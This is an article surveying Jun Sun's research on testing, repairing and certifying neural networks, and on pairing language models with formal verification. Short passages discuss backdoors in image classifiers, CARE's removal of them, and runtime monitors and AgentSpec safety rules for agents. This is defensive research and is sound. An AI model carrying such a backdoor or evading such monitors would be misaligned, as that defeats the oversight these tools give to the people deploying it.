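The journal version also extends ADF to text, where it replaces words with similar ones. On two text datasets, it found 2.68 times as many discriminatory cases as random changes did, and retraining reduced discrimination by 60%. But the replacements do not always have similar meanings to the original word. In one Wikipedia comment, ADF's ten candidates to replace "Jews" included "Christians", "Germans" and "Nazis". A toxic-comment classifier might reasonably classify the comment differently after some of these replacements.

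Later researchers treated ADF as a baseline to improve on. *NeuronFair* (2021) uses the neurons most associated with bias to guide the search and explain the discrimination, and *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* aims to find violations faster. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ADF and its successors often fail to produce natural test cases. Such testing also cannot establish that a network is fair, and *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) warns that the same is true of a newer tool, PyCT.

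### Test coverage and robustness

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. Researchers had proposed similar measures for neural networks. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun's group examined whether such measures correlate with robustness.

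Sun and his colleagues found little correlation between coverage and robustness on MNIST and CIFAR10. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a change to its input a network can withstand. The only positive correlation with robustness was also weak and involved a different coverage measure on CIFAR10. Most of the coverage measures correlated with one another.

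High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a network is robust. It could still help testers find faults, since coverage measures the thoroughness of the testing, not the quality of the system. In 2021 Wang, Sun and others introduced RobOT, a testing method aimed directly at robustness.

### Why Sun turned to AI

In his research statement of December 2023, Sun gives three reasons for working on AI safety. He finds it technically interesting, especially the rivalry between systems that learn, such as large language models, and systems that people construct, such as conventional programs. He thinks it matters now and will matter more as AI spreads. He also sees many real AI systems that formal methods could check for properties such as robustness, fairness and privacy. Solving these problems, he writes, "would certainly prove the usefulness of my research".

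Sun wrote this more than five years after his first paper on adversarial examples, so it may not describe his thinking at the time. In another passage, which fits the earlier work better, he argues that experienced programmers can solve problems that are impossible in theory because they learn from various sources what a program is supposed to do, and that a tool would need machine learning to match them. Learning a model of the water plant from its logs follows similar reasoning, though Sun does not mention the plant in that passage.

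Funding supported the change of direction but probably did not start it. The two main AI grants that Sun led in 2019 came from AI Singapore, a national research programme, and from Huawei. He consulted for Huawei from April 2019 to March 2020 and was a co-investigator on a S$468,035 SMU project on testing and verifying AI, led by David Lo. Sun's first paper on adversarial examples dates from May 2018, before any of these. Huawei was involved by December 2018, when Wang and colleagues acknowledged a grant in collaboration with its Shield Lab.

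## Certified AI and language models at Singapore Management University

Much of Sun's early work on neural networks involved searching for faults, but failing to find any does not prove that a network has none. In 2021 Sun won S$9.34 million from Singapore's Ministry of Education for "The Science of Certified AI Systems", a programme on how to analyse, repair and certify neural networks. He leads it with two SMU colleagues, David Lo and Lingxiao Jiang.

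### Aims and results of the programme

Sun explained the problem in a February 2022 interview with Alvin Lee of SMU's research office. When an ordinary program goes wrong, a programmer can trace the error to a faulty line and correct it. In a neural network, every neuron helps produce the result, so in a sense "every neuron is responsible". Sun proposed measuring which neurons contribute most, and most consistently, to wrong results, and changing those.

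The proposal, which Lee summarised in an August 2025 article, starts with theory. It aims to redefine three ideas from program analysis so that they apply to neural networks:

- **Abstraction** replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps what matters for the analysis.
- **Causality** concerns which part of a system brought about an outcome.
- **Interpretability** concerns whether a person can understand how the system reached its decision.

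The programme would then develop tools to test, debug and verify networks, certification standards for different levels of quality, and recommended ways of building AI systems. In the 2022 interview, Sun promised software that could check a network for robustness and backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular signal sets off. He also said that security depends on the people who collect the training data, so they need strict procedures too.

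The programme has produced research papers and experimental tools, but apparently no certification standard. Lee's 2025 article still lists the standards as yet to be developed, and none of the 31 publications in Sun's research statement of December 2025 is a standard. In Lo's part of the programme, he and Yang Zhou study the problems developers face when they build AI into software. Among other things, they recommend that open-source models come with well-structured documentation.

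### Repairing the neurons most responsible for a fault

Sun's idea of looking for the most responsible neurons is the basis of CARE, a repair method that Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, presented a few months after the interview. Bing Sun of SMU is the first author. CARE changes an existing network instead of retraining it, in three steps:

1. It checks whether the network already has the desired property. If so, it stops.
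2. It holds one neuron x at a fixed value β, runs a sample of inputs through the network, and averages the resulting bad behaviour y. The score is E[y | do(x = β)], where "do" means that CARE sets the neuron's value itself. This helps separate neurons that cause the fault from those that merely vary along with it.
3. It takes the top 10% of neurons and searches for better weights for them. Twenty candidate solutions move through the space of possible weights, each drawn towards the best solution it has found and the best that any of them has found.

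The search minimises (1 − α) × bad behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy), so a larger α gives more weight to preserving accuracy and less to repairing the bad behaviour.

In one example, a network predicted incomes from the Census Income data, and its rates of favourable predictions for women and men differed by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers set a limit of 1 point, which they considered too strict for real use. CARE took two minutes to score the neurons, a few of which stood out. It adjusted 13 neurons, which reduced the gap to 0.7 points and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%.

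Across three such networks, CARE reduced unfairness by 61.9% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. An earlier method that also adjusts selected neurons reduced unfairness by 45.1% and lowered accuracy by 2.2%. On three image classifiers with backdoors, CARE cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 1%.

The researchers also repaired three networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each repaired network broke a safety rule on fewer than 1% of 10,000 test inputs for which the original network had broken it. This is a large improvement, but it could still leave dozens of violations in a system that is supposed to have none. CARE therefore repairs networks without certifying them. It also scores neurons one at a time, so it could miss a group of neurons that causes a fault only in combination.

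### Why overlapping classes limit certificates

A robustness certificate proves that a network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. On the CIFAR10 photographs, the best certified accuracy rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, even though each pixel could change by no more than 2/255 of its range.

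Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, asked whether better methods could keep raising this figure or whether the data set a limit. Ruihan Zhang was Sun's doctoral student. Their explanation rests on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

β = E[1 − maxₖ p(k | x)]

Here p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k. The error is above zero whenever some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog.

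An example with two classes shows why robustness makes this worse. Suppose a machine sorts two equally common kinds of apple by weight, dividing them at 150 grams. One kind weighs 100 to 160 grams and the other 140 to 200, with all weights in each range equally likely. A third of the apples weigh between 140 and 160 grams, where both kinds are equally common, so the machine gets half of those wrong. Its accuracy is 83%, and no other rule does better.

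Now suppose the answer must stay the same when the weight changes by up to 10 grams. Every apple between 140 and 160 grams fails this test, because such a change can move it across the dividing line. Certified accuracy is at most 67%, wherever the line is. Even if the two kinds did not overlap and met exactly at 150 grams, a machine with perfect accuracy would have a certified accuracy of at most 80%.

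In general, requiring robustness spreads the label of each input over its neighbours, which blurs the classes together. Zhang and Sun prove that the Bayes error of the blurred classes is at least as high as that of the original classes. They calculate the limit on certified accuracy by subtracting from 100% the share of inputs that are too close to a boundary and the share of other inputs that even the best classifier would get wrong.

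They tested this on Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes whose distribution is known exactly. The Bayes error is 8.54%, so no classifier can exceed 91.46% accuracy, and an ordinary network reached 91.23%. For ε = 0.15, the calculated limit on certified accuracy is 85.72%. The ordinary network's certified accuracy was about 80%. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%, within 1.5 points of the limit, but its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 89.66%.

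For CIFAR10, Zhang and Sun calculated a limit of 67.49%, less than five points above the best result from 2023. This figure is less certain than the one for Moons because nobody knows the true distribution of the photographs. Zhang and Sun had to estimate it from examples, which is difficult when each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Some researchers also argue that the classes in real datasets are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that people who were asked to classify CIFAR10 images disagreed about the labels of more than a third of them.

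One way to ease the limit is to require only probabilistic robustness, which allows a small share of the neighbouring inputs to receive a different answer. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), overlapping classes still limit accuracy, but the limit is like that of ordinary robustness with a much smaller ε. In the doctoral dissertation *Certifying AI with Robustness and Fairness*, Zhang (2026) builds on this with T&T, which trains a network for probabilistic robustness and tests its robustness again while it is in use.

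### Training a network to stay fair

Zhang and Sun also tried to certify individual fairness for all possible people, including those not in the data. This is hard to prove for a trained network. When other researchers ran a fairness verifier on 25 trained classifiers, it found discrimination in 19 and could not decide on the other six. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) therefore start with a network that is easy to prove fair and try to keep it fair throughout training.

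The starting network has tiny random weights. On Census Income, the same verifier took 38 minutes to prove such a network fair for all 16,000 parts of the input space. On an ordinary trained network for the same task, it completed only 21 parts in almost three hours. The starting network is fair largely because it has learned nothing yet. Its accuracy was 75.4%, about the same as giving everyone the more common answer.

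During training, the method sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with another value at random. This technique, called randomised response, comes from survey research, where it lets people answer sensitive questions without revealing the truth about themselves. With two possible values, the method keeps the true one with probability e^γ/(e^γ + 1). Zhang and Sun choose γ so that weight changes that depend on the protected attribute cancel out on average.

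The table compares this method with ordinary training. "Treated fairly" is the share of test records for which changing the protected attribute does not change the answer.

| Task and protected attribute | Treated fairly: ordinary | Treated fairly: new method | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam, gender | 25.60% | 100% | 84.41% | 84.40% |
| Patient mortality, gender | 64.10% | 100% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
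| Bank marketing, age | 84.19% | 100% | 89.00% | 88.51% |
| Reoffending, race | 90.11% | 100% | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Income, gender | 96.36% | 100% | 83.30% | 83.23% |

Only the reoffending task lost much accuracy. Training on the income data took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while an earlier method that certifies fairness only around individual inputs took 497 seconds. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with about 8.4 million weights, which reached 84.93% accuracy on the same data. They could train such a large network because their method does not require a verifier to check the finished network.

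However, the guarantee is weaker than a verifier's proof. In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun prove that a network is *expected* to remain fair after an update. They assume that updates are small and rely on random effects averaging out. They limit the probability of a large deviation but do not rule it out. The perfect scores in the table cover only the test records, so they do not show whether the networks are fair to everyone.

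Leaving the protected attribute out of the input would also satisfy this definition of fairness, and it is much simpler. A network that never receives a person's sex cannot change its answer when only the sex changes. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with such a network, so it is unclear what randomising the attribute adds.

### The case for joining language models to formal methods

Since 2024 Sun has also worked on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on agents, which use such models to plan and take actions. *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither language models nor formal methods are enough by themselves. Yedi Zhang of NUS is the first of its twelve authors, who include Sun, Dong and Dong's former student Jing Sun. They presented the paper at the International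 Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver. A longer roadmap, *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, had appeared in December 2024.

Their case begins with the weaknesses of language models and formal methods. A language model produces likely text, which may be false or illogical. Letting it look up documents gives it better facts but does not ensure that it reasons correctly from them. Formal methods can prove that a conclusion follows, but writing the specification takes expertise and time. Older expert systems also reasoned by strict rules, but they worked badly on cases the rules did not cover.

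Zhang, Cai and colleagues propose using language models and formal tools to make up for each other's weaknesses. Language models would translate ordinary language into formal specifications, build models for a model checker and suggest proof steps. Formal tools would check the results and return any errors for correction. They would also solve logic problems for the language models, generate factual questions to test them, and monitor their behaviour.

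One of their examples uses PAT. They asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to model a car that should never let its owner lock the key inside. GPT-4o's first attempt allowed someone standing near the car to leave the key inside even when the door was locked. PAT found a sequence of steps that led to this, and GPT-4o used it to correct the design. In the new version, the owner could leave the key inside only while the door was open, and could lock the door only when holding the key nearby or sitting in the car. PAT then verified that the key could not be locked in.

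The example shows how a model checker can catch a language model's mistake, but one success does not show how often the method works. PAT also checks only the property it receives. If the language model writes a property that does not match what the user wants, PAT may correctly prove something useless. A person still has to check the translation, although that may be easier than writing the specification from scratch.

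Others have taken up similar ideas. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero argued in 2026 for formally verifying the dialogue of agents based on language models. According to Singapore Management University's *External Research Grants*, Lo is a co-investigator on a national project to train language models to reason about whether programs are correct.

### Whether proofs can scale

One objection is that proofs about neural networks do not scale to large models. The fairness results support this objection, since a verifier could not prove any of 25 trained classifiers fair, even though they were tiny compared with language models, which have billions of weights. Certified training has worked on larger networks, but the property it certified, robustness to tiny changes in small photographs, is much simpler than telling the truth or following instructions.

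Zhang, Cai and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that existing neural network verifiers are losing relevance as language models become more complex, and give three reasons:

- A language model may answer the same question differently each time.
- The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 items.
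- Nobody has a formal specification of good behaviour in open-ended conversation.

However, the objection is to proofs about the language model itself. In the car example, PAT proved something about a small model of a car, and the proof did not depend on how GPT-4o worked. The same approach can apply to a program or plan that a language model writes, if someone can specify what it should do. The effort required depends on the size of the program or plan, not the size of the language model.

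Zhang, Cai and colleagues suggest monitoring behaviour that nobody can prove safe in advance. A monitor checks a formally stated property against what the system does as it runs. This needs far less computation than a proof, but covers only the behaviour observed. They add that many existing monitors use vague definitions, such as treating consistent answers as a sign that a model is not making things up. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced a language for writing safety rules for agents and reported that it prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases involving code-writing agents.

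Sun also leads an SMU project that applies the causal approach behind CARE to the security of large models. The project description compares many existing defences to bandages because they treat the symptoms of an attack rather than its causes.

### Sun's views in 2024 and 2025

In his December 2024 research statement, Sun writes that the importance of AI safety and security "cannot be overstated", because responsible development and use of AI depend on them. He hopes formal reasoning can make complex technology more predictable and help create a world that is more secure and "more conducive to human flourishing". Success for him would be either a theory that changes how researchers approach AI safety or a method that industry widely adopts. His December 2025 statement repeats these views almost word for word. Neither statement discusses regulation or the risk of human extinction.

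In both statements, Sun also asks whether AI could replace human programmers, a question he says could affect millions of software engineers. His group is running studies to find out, and he does not predict the answer. In 2024 he asked whether it could happen "in the near future", and in 2025 whether it could happen "soon". The rest of the passage is the same, so the new wording is only weak evidence that his expectations have changed.
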